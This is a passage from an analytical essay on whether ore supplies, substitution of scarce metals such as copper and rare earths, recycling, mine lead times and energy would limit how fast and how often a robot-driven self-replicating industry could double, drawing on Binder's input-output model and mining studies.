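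Bardi's 10 MJ is also a theoretical minimum, and a real machine might need several times as much. Separating aluminium from oxygen takes at least 31 MJ per kilogram, but the whole process starting from bauxite uses about 212 MJ. Another commenter argues that the energy needed could be lower, because extracting a metal doesn't require breaking every bond in the rock. Desalination plants remove salt from seawater without splitting the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and a chemical that dissolved only the copper would save most of the energy. Landfills may also be richer than ordinary rock.

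The amount of material and energy an industry would need to build from ordinary rock depends mostly on the mix of elements in its products. Copper makes up about 0.06% of today's human-made mass, ten times its share of the crust. Matching that mix would take 10 kilograms of rock and at least 100 MJ for each kilogram of product. The world's machinery and electrical products are about 2% copper. Making them from ordinary rock would take about 300 kilograms of rock and 3,000 MJ per kilogram, compared with about 23 MJ for a kilogram of steel. If the copper content fell to the crust's 0.006%, one kilogram of rock and 10 MJ would be enough.

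## Replacing scarce metals with common ones

An industry that needed no scarce metals could keep growing long after copper mines ran out of ore, because iron and aluminium are abundant in ordinary rock and have no mineralogical barrier.

### How complete the switch has to be

Most designs would still need a little copper. Suppose engineers cut the copper in each tonne of machinery to a fraction $f$ of today's amount. The same copper then goes into $1/f$ times as much machinery, and the number of doublings becomes

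$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{L}{S}\right) + \log_2\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)$$

For known and expected deposits, $L/S$ is about 6.4. The table assumes that people also recycle all the old copper.

| Copper per tonne of machinery, compared with today | Doublings with known and expected deposits | Doublings with deposits to 3.3 km |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 9.9 |
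| 1% | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.1% | 12.7 | 16.6 |

Replacing nine-tenths of the copper allows industry 3.3 more doublings, which would take 66 years at the slow pace but little more than three years at the fast one. To reach fifteen doublings on known and expected deposits, industry could use only 1/5,000 as much copper per unit as it does today.

Manufacturers could stop replacing copper once machinery contained 0.3% as much of it as today. The concentration of copper in machinery would then be no higher than in ordinary rock, so a plant that dissolved rock for its iron and aluminium could get enough copper from the same rock.

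### The age of substitutability

Goeller and Weinberg (1978), two scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, made the classic case for a complete switch in *The Age of Substitutability*, which they first gave as a lecture, *Age of substitutability* (1975). They traced the uses of mercury and found that other materials or methods could replace it. From this and similar evidence they concluded that people could live on practically inexhaustible minerals with little loss in their standard of living, relying mainly on glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminium and magnesium. The exceptions were phosphorus, a few trace elements that crops need, and fossil fuels.

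Twelve elements make up 99.23% of the continental crust, according to *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* (Ayres, 2005). They include iron, aluminium, magnesium, manganese, silicon, calcium and titanium. All other elements, including copper, make up the remaining 0.77%.

Ayres, a physicist, doubts the conclusion. Successful replacements for mercury don't prove that every metal has one. Even mercury has no substitute in some uses, because it is liquid at room temperature and dissolves gold and silver. Ayres also argues that engineers already use the best possible material for some jobs, such as glass for windows.

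Two of the three exceptions, phosphorus and the trace elements, matter much more to farms than to factories. Carbon, the third, matters more to factories because steelmakers use it to remove oxygen from iron ore, and plastics and carbon fibre consist largely of it. It isn't among the twelve abundant elements. The air holds about 900 Gt of carbon, less than the mass of everything people have built, but limestone and similar rocks hold tens of millions of Gt.

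Carbon is available without fossil fuels, but obtaining it takes considerable energy. Chemists have used the Sabatier reaction to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen since around 1900. Ayres overlooked this reaction and concluded that only plants can turn carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons.

### Aluminium in place of copper

Most copper carries electricity, and aluminium is the only common metal that could take over most of that work. It conducts about 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium wire needs a larger cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses:

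$$\frac{1}{0.61} \approx 1.64$$

The wire is about 28% wider. Aluminium is also much lighter, at 2.70 grams per cubic centimetre against 8.96 for copper, so the aluminium wire weighs

$$1.64 \times \frac{2.70}{8.96} \approx 0.49$$

times as much as the copper one. Overhead power lines are mostly aluminium already, since lighter wires need fewer and weaker towers.

Copper is harder to replace in motors, because the wire sits in slots in an iron core. Thicker aluminium wire needs larger slots, which make the whole motor larger. For the same output, an aluminium-wound motor or transformer is about 1.3 times as large and heavy as a copper-wound one. Ayres thinks the economic losses would be substantial, since the motors would also run hotter and waste more electricity. He adds that nobody uses aluminium in household wiring or electrical equipment.

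Aluminium can replace copper in many electrical uses. American builders wired many houses with it in the 1960s and early 1970s, until loose connections caused fires, and many transformers have aluminium windings today. Making a motor bigger can recover most of the efficiency lost by using aluminium. If every machine in the industry became 30% heavier, the iron supply would allow about 0.4 fewer doublings, which it can spare.

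Aluminium takes more energy to make than copper, roughly 212 MJ per kilogram from bauxite. About half a kilogram of aluminium conducts as well as a kilogram of copper, and making it takes about 104 MJ, compared with 53 MJ for the copper from today's ore. If copper ore fell below a grade of about 0.2%, aluminium would take less energy, but that is close to the poorest grade ordinary mills can handle, and copper mining would already be very difficult. The comparison is rough because it adds heat and electricity together.

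The quantities of aluminium needed to replace copper look manageable. Replacing the next 870 Mt of copper would take about 430 Mt of aluminium, which today's smelters could produce in six years. Mining that much copper would take 38 years at today's rate.

A reasonable guess is that present technology could replace nine-tenths of copper, since most of it carries power through cables and windings, or water through pipes that could be plastic. That would allow about six doublings, or ten with the deeper deposits. Replacing 99% would mean redesigning compact motors, connectors and much electronic equipment, where copper's advantages are greatest.

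### Magnets for robot motors

Robot joints need motors that are strong for their weight. The best ones use magnets of neodymium, iron and boron. Praseodymium behaves so much like neodymium that magnet makers use the two together. Both are light rare earths. Manufacturers replace a little of them with dysprosium or terbium, two heavy rare earths, so that the magnet keeps its strength when hot.

Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that a humanoid robot contains 2 to 4.5 kg of these magnets, including 0.57 to 1.3 kg of the light rare earths and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. The dysprosium figure is less certain because robot makers don't disclose which grade of magnet they use. A grade one step higher or lower in heat resistance would change the figure by up to half.

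The table compares demand with what the world sold in 2024. Alden counts a kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kg of dysprosium because terbium protects a magnet that much better. The last row applies Alden's per-robot figures to the 10 billion robots that Elon Musk predicts by 2040.

| Robots built per year | Source of the figure | Demand for light rare earths, as a share of supply | Demand for heavy rare earths, as a share of supply |
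|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | Goldman Sachs, base case for 2035 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 million | Bank of America Institute, for 2035 | 11% | 12% |
| 1 billion | Implied by Musk's prediction | 11 times | 12 times |

Electric cars already use about 31% of the supply of heavy rare earths, as much as 26 million robots a year would. Existing mines could therefore supply several million robots a year without much difficulty, but not a billion.

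The market analyst Ryan Castilloux told S&P Global that building 10 billion robots would take more than 100 times the current annual output of rare-earth magnets. Alden's figures give a similar result, with 10 billion robots containing about 106 times the light rare earths sold in 2024. At today's mix of ores, supplying them would require mining about 40 Mt of rare-earth oxides, nearly half of the roughly 90 Mt in reserves before the USGS cut its figure for Brazil. The number of robots would reach 10 billion after doubling 20 times from about 10,000, and one more doubling would use up nearly all of those reserves.

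Rare earths are not especially rare in the crust. Neodymium is nearly as common as copper, and exploration could probably add to its reserves, as it could for other metals.

Estimates of the copper in a robot differ much more. Castilloux estimates that 10 billion robots would need four times current annual copper production, or about 9 kg each, while S&P Global estimates 16.5 Mt, or under 2 kg each. Even the higher figure is only about 2% of the world's copper resources.

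Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, which causes less trouble for robots than for cars. A robot needs about 16 kg of light rare earths per kilogram of dysprosium, and mines now supply about 18 kg of light rare earths per kilogram of heavy ones. Car magnets run hotter and need a much larger share of the heavy elements. At very large scale, though, the robot industry would have to store or dump large amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which have few uses in magnets.

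Robot makers can use less magnet material by raising gear ratios, which lets a small, fast motor do the work of a large one. Western humanoids tend to have high gear ratios, and their magnet mass is near the 2 kg end of the range. Chinese designs more often use bigger motors with little gearing, which saves the cost of precision gears.

Ferrite magnets, made mainly from iron oxide, need no rare earths. They store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, but a motor designed around them needs to be only about 30% heavier for the same torque. Alden thinks they could serve most robot joints, though hands have too little room for them. Ferrites usually contain strontium or barium. Strontium is hard to replace in its main uses, but it is several times more common in the crust than copper.

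Iron nitride would be better still, since iron and nitrogen are both plentiful and the compound could in theory make a stronger magnet than neodymium does. But an opposing magnetic field can demagnetise it quite easily, and it breaks down at a little over 200°C. Proterial and Aichi Steel in Japan are also developing permanent magnets without rare earths.

Some motors have no permanent magnets and create the whole magnetic field with electric current. Using one to hold a robot's arm still would drain the battery and heat the joint. Cars rarely need to hold a position, so Alden expects these motors to suit cars better, which would leave more magnets for robots. Fixed factory machinery could also use these motors, since its weight hardly matters. Rare earths therefore limit how light and nimble the robots can be, but probably not how large the industry grows.

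### The argument from past shortages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar guess that raw materials won't hold back a self-replicating industry. One of their two reasons is that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people got around them by using less, switching to other materials and mining better. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason for this to stop just when robots overtake human workers, and they are suspicious of claims that an essential resource will end growth, since such claims have often been wrong.

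Many past warnings about resource shortages have been false alarms. *Scarce or Abundant?* (Neumayer, 2000) starts with Malthus, who expected food production to limit population in 1798 because he underestimated technical progress. Jevons worried in 1865 that Britain's coal would become too expensive, but he underestimated other fuels. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report to the Club of Rome, predicted that mineral shortages would stop growth in the 21st century. Nineteenth-century American builders used timber for almost everything. As the forests shrank, coal, steel, cement and plastics replaced it, and the economy kept growing.

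Neumayer describes economists' argument that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which leads buyers to switch to something else, miners to work poorer ore, recyclers to collect more scrap, and engineers to look for ways to use less. He considers this plausible but unprovable, and warns that optimists who rely on past success are extrapolating, which is the mistake they accuse pessimists of making. *The Macroecology of Sustainability* adds that scarce resources can make each other scarcer, as when poorer copper ore takes more fuel to mine.

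The history of substitution is also a poor guide to an industry that doubles every year, which would have only a few years to replace a scarce metal. Past economies took decades to double, so builders and engineers had a generation to replace timber or coal.

Engineers have also often replaced common materials with mixtures of rarer ones because the mixtures worked better. Graedel, Harper and colleagues point out in *On the materials basis of modern society* (2013) that people widely used fewer than a dozen materials a century ago, whereas a modern computer chip contains more than 60 elements. When civil war in Zaire cut the supply of cobalt in the 1970s, General Motors and other companies developed excellent magnets without it, the neodymium magnets that robot makers now worry about.

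People often cite a bet from 1980 as evidence for the optimists. The economist Julian Simon let the biologist Paul Ehrlich choose $1,000 worth of metals, and Ehrlich picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If they cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. They cost less, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later re-ran the bet for ten-year periods from 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 60% of them. The result depends heavily on the starting year, because metal prices rise and fall with the world economy. Neither the bet nor the re-runs test what happens when demand doubles every year.

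The historical record is good evidence that shortages won't stop slow growth for many decades, but weak evidence about fast growth unless AI speeds up the search for substitutes as much as it speeds up industry.

### The argument from the human body

Davidson and Hadshar's other reason is that people prove that capable "humanoid robots" can be made of abundant elements. Oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen make up about 96% of the body's mass, and a person contains only about a tenth of a gram of copper. They argue that once technology is good enough, energy will limit the number of robots before materials do, though resources could still be a bottleneck until then. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as people.

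The human body can walk, lift, thread a needle and repair itself with almost no scarce metal, which shows that no law of physics makes dexterous machines depend on neodymium or copper.

Even common elements would run short in the forms that are easiest to use. If 100 trillion robots had the composition of the human body, they would contain about 1,300 Gt of carbon, more than all the carbon in the air. They would also need about 70 Gt of phosphorus, several times what known phosphate reserves contain. Ordinary rock holds far more of both, but extracting them would take more energy.

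A body also can't make steel, because most proteins unfold well below 100°C and steel melts at around 1,500°C. Steelmaking needs little that is scarce. Furnaces have steel shells and linings of magnesia, alumina or silica brick, and the electrodes in an electric furnace are carbon. The materials that are difficult to replace are the copper in the motors and the alloys in the rollers and cutting tools.

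Chip plants are a harder case, because nothing in biology makes a chip. The human brain computes with common elements on about 20 watts, but industry could use that approach only if it learned to manufacture something like brains, which nobody knows how to do.

The argument is therefore convincing about what is eventually possible, but it has little bearing on the first several doublings. Those doublings will use roughly present-day machines, and an industry that doubles every year completes them in less time than engineers usually take to develop a new alloy.

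### Metals without a good replacement

Graedel and colleagues tried to measure how replaceable metals are. For 62 metals and semi-metals, they listed the uses that accounted for at least 80% of consumption in 2008. They looked for the best substitute in each use by asking materials scientists and product designers and searching the literature, then rated it exemplary, good, adequate or poor. They rated boron nitride an adequate substitute for tungsten in hard cutting tools, which use half of all tungsten, and molybdenum a good one in light filaments and tool steel.

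None of the 62 metals studied has an excellent substitute in all its major uses, and for a dozen the substitutes are inadequate or don't seem to exist. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead lack good replacements, while dysprosium, rhodium and rhenium score low or very low. The researchers argue that for some products, no price would produce a substitute that works as well.

These ratings are less discouraging for a self-replicating industry than they look. They measure how well a substitute performs, and an industry short of copper could accept worse performance, such as heavier motors. They also don't account for how much of each metal exists. Manganese has no good replacement, but it hardly needs one because it is one of the twelve abundant elements. However, the best substitute for a rare earth or a platinum metal is usually another metal from the same group, which is probably scarce for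 the same reasons.

Chromium is a more serious problem because it makes stainless steel resist corrosion. *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys* concludes that nothing can fully replace it, although adding aluminium and silicon reduces the amount needed. The review suggests replacing the tungsten and vanadium in tool steel with niobium or titanium, but notes that official lists class both substitutes as critical. These lists reflect who controls the supply as well as how much there is, so they include silicon even though it makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust.

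*Solutions for Critical Raw Materials under Extreme Conditions* reports that several metals are irreplaceable only in the most demanding uses. Coatings can reduce the amount of metal needed in those uses, since a part often needs chromium only at its surface.

Rhenium and iridium are so rare that even small uses could exhaust them. Rhenium, which makes up about one part per billion of the crust, strengthens the hottest blades in jet engines, but General Electric has developed alloys with little or none of it. One type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kg of iridium per gigawatt. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 19 gigawatts. Alkaline electrolysers also make hydrogen and need no iridium or other platinum metals.

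The electrolyser example shows why a metal-by-metal comparison can mislead. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* distinguishes replacing one element with another from replacing a whole material in a device. Engineers can also change the device or drop the service it provides. A self-replicating industry could do without jet engines, but not without cutting tools, bearings or chips. Nobody has yet listed the minimum set of scarce elements such an industry would need, the way NASA's team did for its lunar factory.

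### Recycling in a growing industry

A 2011 UN Environment Programme review of about 60 metals found that only 18 had more than half of the metal in discarded products recycled, while 34 had less than 1% recycled. According to C&EN, a chemistry magazine, less than 1% of lithium was recycled at about the same time, and almost no phosphate was recycled apart from that in animal manure and sewage. Lithium recycling has probably grown since then, because many more batteries have worn out.

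Even perfect recycling would supply little of what a fast-growing industry needs, because its scrap dates from a time when it was smaller. If products last $T_p$ years, the industry doubles every $T$ years and recyclers recover a fraction $r$, then old scrap can supply this share of the new material:

$$r \times 2^{-T_p/T}$$

| Growth | Life of products | Share from scrap if recyclers recover everything | Share from scrap if they recover half |
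|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 100% | 50% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 30 years | 35% | 18% |
| Doubles every 5 years | 15 years | 13% | 6% |
| Doubles every year | 5 years | 3% | 2% |

China's nickel in 2005 fell somewhere near the third row of the table. Graedel and colleagues found that more than ten times as much nickel was entering use as leaving it, and that most of the scrap was factory waste. In rich countries the amount of iron per person seems to level off eventually, so they could come to rely mostly on scrap, but the amount of metal in a self-replicating industry keeps growing as long as the industry copies itself.

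Metals are harder to recover when they are mixed. A chip contains tiny amounts of dozens of elements, and separating them can cost more than they are worth. Steelmakers can't easily remove copper or tin from molten scrap, because oxygen reacts with the iron first, so these metals can build up in the steel with each round of recycling. The review *Sustainable metals* notes that most recycling today is downcycling, in which the recovered metal goes into less demanding products. According to the review, it is still an open question which elements recyclers can separate from each other, and at what cost.

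These losses would matter most after growth ended. Suppose an industry has used up its copper deposits and its machines last five years. If recyclers recover half the copper each time, the amount in use halves every five years. If they recover 95%, it takes about 68 years to halve.

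## How fast mining and construction can grow

Even with enough ore and good substitutes, an industry would stall if its mines and building sites fell behind. Doubling all human-made mass in a year would initially require adding material at about nine times the rate at which people now extract it for all purposes. Whether this rules out yearly doubling depends on whether mines can multiply along with everything else and how long each new one takes to open.

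### Tonnes a year

The formula for net addition, $S \ln 2 / T$, converts a doubling time $T$ into a yearly tonnage. The table gives the rate at the start of the doubling period, and this rate doubles by the end of the period.

| Stock that doubles | Every 20 years (Gt a year) | Every 2 years (Gt a year) | Every year (Gt a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made mass in 2020, 1,100 Gt | 38 | 380 | 760 |
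| Human-made mass in 2026, 1,400 Gt | 49 | 490 | 970 |
| Machines with their buildings, 50 Gt | 1.7 | 17 | 35 |

People now extract 106 Gt of material a year, up from 30 Gt in 1970, according to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. The total includes crops, timber and fossil fuels as well as ores, sand and gravel. A summary of the report by CSIRO, the Australian research agency, gives a projection of about 160 Gt for 2060, a sixth of what yearly doubling would need in the first year.

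The gap is wider than a factor of nine, because only about 37 Gt of what people extract today ends up as a net addition to the stock, and 970 Gt is 26 times that amount. A self-replicating industry wouldn't have to grow more food, so the increase in extraction would be between 9 and 26 times.

People also move far more rock than they use. In *Humans are the most significant global geomorphological driving force*, the geologist Anthony Cooper and colleagues (2018) estimated that people moved 316 Gt in 2015, more than 24 times what the major rivers carry to the sea. They used a century of production figures for minerals, metals and cement and the associated waste, according to the British Geological Survey's *Humans overtake nature as the biggest contributors to landscape evolution*, and added construction, dredging and land reclamation. Hooke's older estimate, in *Human Impacts on the Landscape*,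 was 30 to 35 Gt, but it omitted farming, dams and commercial buildings.

By Cooper's figure, people moved about 10 tonnes of earth in 2015 for each tonne they added to the stock. At the same ratio, doubling a stock of 1,400 Gt in a year would require moving earth at an initial rate of about 10,000 Gt a year, enough to cover all land to a depth of 3 centimetres. Some of today's digging is for coal and wouldn't grow in proportion, which would lower the ratio, but poorer metal ores would raise it.

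An industry of 50 Gt that doubled in a year would add 50 Gt, about a third more than the world now adds annually, but in a different mix of materials. If 14 Gt of the industry is metal, the first doubling would take another 14 Gt of metal, and mines produce only about 1.6 Gt of iron a year.

### Mines can multiply too

Today's extraction rate would be a limit only if the number of mines stayed the same. A self-replicating industry would also copy its excavators, trucks and crushers. If mining equipment doubles every year and each machine handles as much material as before, extraction doubles every year.

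Mining machines also quickly move enough ore to replace their own material. A truck that carries 300 tonnes weighs about 200 tonnes empty and might make 30 trips a day, moving 9,000 tonnes. The iron for another truck takes roughly 500 tonnes of ore, which the first truck can haul in less than two hours. Most of the time needed to add a truck goes into smelting the metal, making the parts and preparing the site.

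Today's mines could also supply a small industry for years. Suppose its machinery is 2% copper, like the world's machinery and electrical products now, and doubles in mass every year. It would need all the copper the world mines, 23 Mt a year, once it had about 1.7 Gt of machinery containing 33 Mt of copper. Starting from 0.05 Gt, it would reach that size in five years. If it could buy only a quarter of the world's mined copper, its supply would run short after three years.

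After that it would need new mines every year, and it would have to have begun them some years earlier.

### What waiting costs

A tonne of steel in a half-built smelter produces nothing until the smelter opens. If the same steel had gone into working machines, in an economy growing at rate $g$, it would have become $e^{gL}$ tonnes after $L$ years. So if material sits idle for $L$ years before it produces anything, the effective material requirement is $e^{gL}$ times as large.

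| Wait before the material is useful | Cost multiplier if the economy doubles every 20 years | Cost multiplier if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.02 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.04 | 2 |
| 3 years | 1.11 | 8 |
| 16 years | 1.7 | 65,536 |

Builders usually deliver material throughout construction, so on average it waits about half the construction time for the factory to be finished, or three months for a factory built in six. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

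Other plants take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two to three years for a very large data centre or a power plant, and four to five for a new plant that makes the most advanced chips. If the economy doubled every year, a chip plant that took five years to build would effectively cost nearly six times as much as one built instantly, even if its materials were tied up for only half that time.

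### Binder's model of the whole economy

Binder's input-output model shows how much these costs slow an economy in which some industries have longer delays than others. It finds the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together while each supplies what the others need.

In a made-up economy with two industries, one machine in a steel mill makes a tonne of steel a year. One machine in a workshop makes two new machines a year, and each new machine takes a tonne of steel. Nothing wears out. With 300 machines, growth is fastest with 200 in mills and 100 in workshops, because the mills then make exactly the 200 tonnes that the workshops can use. The economy gains 200 machines a year, a growth rate of 0.67 per year. With 150 machines in each industry, the workshops run short of steel and the rate falls to 0.5.

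A delay lowers the rate further. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the rule for an economy that makes one kind of good, where $a$ is the growth rate without delays:

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

If $a$ is 0.67, a one-year delay cuts growth to 0.43 and a three-year delay cuts it to 0.28. Delays also make better machines much less helpful. If each machine produced twice as much, growth without delays would double to 1.33, but growth with a three-year delay would rise only from 0.28 to 0.40.

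For the real economy, the first row of the table assumes that labour is free and that plants run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. Binder calls this operating schedule emergency utilisation. Each later row adds a cost to the row above.

| Cost added | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
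| Twice the equipment for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |

Poorer metal ores account for little of the fall from 0.79 to 0.70. Binder tested what would happen if extraction needed more equipment per unit of output.

| Industry that needs more equipment | Growth rate with twice as much | With 5 times as much | With 10 times as much |
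|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ore mining | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 |
| All extraction | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 |

With the increases Binder expects over the next several doublings, poorer mineral ores together lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil and gas extraction has a much larger effect because it uses far more equipment than metal mining. People have already burned about half of the recoverable oil, and an economy four times today's size would use up most of the rest.

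The other large reduction in growth comes from construction delays. Growth falls from 0.79 to 0.68 if the delay for buildings and other structures averages six months, to 0.60 if it averages a year, and to 0.49 if it averages two years. The overall figure of 0.59 assumes delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

That figure is probably too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder intends the doubled cost of extraction to cover a switch to renewable power as well, but the model gives a growth rate of only 0.45 a year for an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 for one powered by nuclear, both before construction delays. If delays reduced growth by the same proportion as in the main estimate, the rate would be about 0.4, a doubling every 21 months. In a later article, Binder likewise says that without fossil fuels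 the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

### What the model assumes

Binder assumes that robots and AI can do all the work, that robots cost $30,000 each, and that industry otherwise uses 2017 methods. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46. The result doesn't depend much on using American data, since a coarser version of the model gives comparable rates for other rich countries.

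The model also describes an economy already set up for growth. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, then two more to double again.

Binder also leaves out the time that regulators take. The later, more detailed treatment of delays assumes that builders work as fast as anyone has managed, and it ignores queues for equipment. A power transformer takes about three months to make, for example, but buyers now wait years for one. Ignoring the queue is reasonable for an economy that has been growing steadily, since it would have built enough transformer factories, but much less so for the first few years.

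Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a different reason to expect slower growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they argue that "weak links" would limit a growth explosion, because when production needs many tasks at once, those that improve slowly hold back the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, or only about five years of growth. The reply fails if the missing input is something that more workers can't supply, such as a permit.

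Demand could run out too, but probably not soon. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. That is fair, because calculating a maximum growth rate doesn't establish whether people would choose to invest enough to reach it.

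### How long a mine takes to open

A mine's lead time is usually the time from discovering the deposit to first production. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, studied 232 mines and projects for the data company S&P Global and found an average of 16 years. The average was 14 years for the 203 mines that had opened, and will be nearly 30 for the other 29 if they open when expected.

Most of the time needed to open a mine goes into exploration and studies. In 2023 S&P Global looked at 127 mines that had opened since 2002 and found lead times of 6 to 32 years. Exploration and studies averaged 11 years for nickel mines, 11.9 for gold and 12.4 for copper. The International Energy Agency found that 35 projects took almost 17 years on average, including 1.8 years for construction planning and permits and 2.6 for construction.

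Developers spend many of these years waiting for money. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, 12 of them between the end of its feasibility studies and its opening, while the mine changed owners and its developers struggled to raise capital. Some of the slowest nickel mines date from the 1980s and 1990s, when the metal was cheap. Faster growth in demand would remove that kind of delay.

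*From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reports that mines opened between 2020 and 2024 took 17.8 years on average, nearly three times as long as those opened in the 1990s. Part of this increase is real. S&P Global found a rise from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those opened in 2020–2023, and attributed it to longer exploration, studies, permitting and fundraising.

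The comparison with the 1990s is much weaker. The 2026 sample includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so a mine that opened by 1999 can't have taken longer than nine years. The average for unopened projects is biased toward longer times, because the faster projects from the same years have already opened and are no longer counted.

Averages for single countries depend even more on which mines are in the sample. The 2023 study's average for the United States was 13 years, based on only three mines. S&P Global (2024) included projects that weren't yet operating and found an average of almost 29 years, while Manalo (2025) found 19.1.

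### Do mines set the pace?

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued in the comments that Davidson and Hadshar ignored mining in their one-year doubling time. When robots make labour cheap, the reader said, land, energy and raw materials become the scarce inputs and their prices soar. Companies can't open new mines quickly, because exploration takes over a decade and permits and construction take more than four years. They also have to build mines where the ore is, whereas they can build robot factories almost anywhere.

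Davidson replied that the estimate already includes the cost of materials, since it compares the value industry adds with the capital it uses. This is only partly convincing, because the estimate uses today's prices, and mining has had decades to expand to meet today's demand.

Davidson's better reply was that mining capacity could double in less than three years even if each mine took three years to build. The number of robots could double every year while builders started enough mines to multiply mining capacity by eight every three years. This would take a larger share of the robots' work, but mines cost much less than the rest of industry.

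Binder's figures support Davidson on this point. Suppose every mine for metals and other minerals took three years to build, so that its materials waited a year and a half on average. At Binder's growth rates, mining capital would effectively cost three times as much. The losses Binder calculates for those industries would together lower growth only from 0.79 to about 0.75. If all the material had to wait the full three years, growth would be about 0.67.

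The critic also asked who would finance a mine if AI drove interest rates up. High interest rates express the same cost of waiting in money. A lender who could double their money every year elsewhere would want eight dollars back after three years for each dollar lent, and metal prices would have to rise enough to cover that return. Davidson said the estimates already allow for expensive capital, and that builders could save money by making less durable equipment.

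However, Davidson's answer requires someone to start the extra mines early. If an industry began doubling this year, any mines it started would take about three years to open, and until then it would depend on existing mines and projects already under way. By the earlier estimate, existing mines could supply a small industry for three to five years, so supply would be tight at first, but growth would not be impossible.

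Exploration takes much longer than construction, but it needn't hold back the first several doublings, because geologists have already found many unmined deposits. Identified deposits held about 1.5 Gt of unmined copper in 2015, and mines have taken out roughly 0.2 Gt since. An industry that started with 0.05 Gt of machinery, containing 1 Mt of copper, could double about ten times before it used up the rest. If it doubled every year, it would have about ten years to find more deposits. Companies now spend very little on exploration. S&P Global (2026) puts the world's budget for finding metals other than iron at $12.4 billion in 2025, down for the third year in a row, and a record low share of it went to looking in new places. A larger budget and more drilling robots would surely speed up the search, but nobody knows by how much.

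Chip plants could be a worse bottleneck than mines. A reader commenting on Binder's analysis suggested that producing advanced chips fast enough would be the hardest part of doubling industry every year, because the plants are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital, and that builders could make up for long lead times by starting more plants. That works in steady growth, for the same reason it works for mines, but the first new plants would still take four or five years.

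### Permits, water and waste

Adding robots can shorten construction but not court cases. According to Manalo's 2026 study, permit problems are the main reason mines due to open from 2026 onwards are late.

The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona, which Rio Tinto is developing, lies under land that Native American tribes hold sacred. In 2025 a federal court blocked a land swap that the mine needs, but it allowed the swap in March 2026. The project has passed its federal environmental review but still lacks state permits for water, air and waste. Production could start in the mid-2030s, about forty years after the discovery of the deposit.

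Ecuador's government licensed the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked the licence that October, after farmers, Indigenous groups and local authorities protested that the mine would sit beside an important water source.

Waste causes similar disputes. Tailings are the wet, finely ground rock left after a mill removes the metal. The mine at Papua New Guinea's Wafi-Golpu copper and gold deposit, discovered in 1990, won't open before 2030, partly because the national and provincial governments disagree over a plan to put its tailings in the deep sea.

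Yearly doubling would make such disputes much bigger. Doubling the copper now in use would take about 200 Gt of ore at today's grade, and nearly all of it would become tailings, enough to cover Greater London to a depth of more than 80 metres. The mills would use roughly half a tonne of fresh water per tonne of ore, or about 100 cubic kilometres in total. That is 2 or 3% of what people take from rivers and aquifers in a year, but much of the world's copper ore is in deserts.

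Some of the delay comes from government permitting. Permits can take seven to ten years in the United States, compared with about two in Australia and Canada, according to S&P Global's 2023 study. Many governments have passed reforms to speed up approvals, though Manalo expects local communities and Indigenous groups to keep a decisive role.

Binder thinks that regulation would slow an automated economy but not stop it, because an industry banned in one country could move to another, where someone would allow it for the profits. This is more plausible for factories than for mines, because an orebody can't move. Local opposition has prevented mining at some of the largest known undeveloped copper deposits. A government willing to override that opposition could open mines much faster than these averages suggest. The industry could also avoid some disputes by using more iron and aluminium, which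 need much less digging per tonne than copper.

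## Whether materials or energy runs short first

Ore limits how many times an industry can double, and mines limit how quickly it can double. Energy can limit both the number and the speed of doublings. Expressing the energy limit in doublings makes it comparable with the material limits, and the first step is to find how much energy one doubling takes.

### The energy in one doubling

Embodied energy is the energy used to produce a kilogram of material or a finished object. The table gives the mass of each material multiplied by its typical embodied energy per kilogram, assuming that today's 1,400 Gt of human-made mass has the same mix of materials as in 2020. The figure for metals is an average for steel with a little aluminium and copper. An exajoule (EJ) is a billion billion joules.

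| Material | Mass (Gt) | Embodied energy (MJ per kg) | Energy for one doubling (EJ) |
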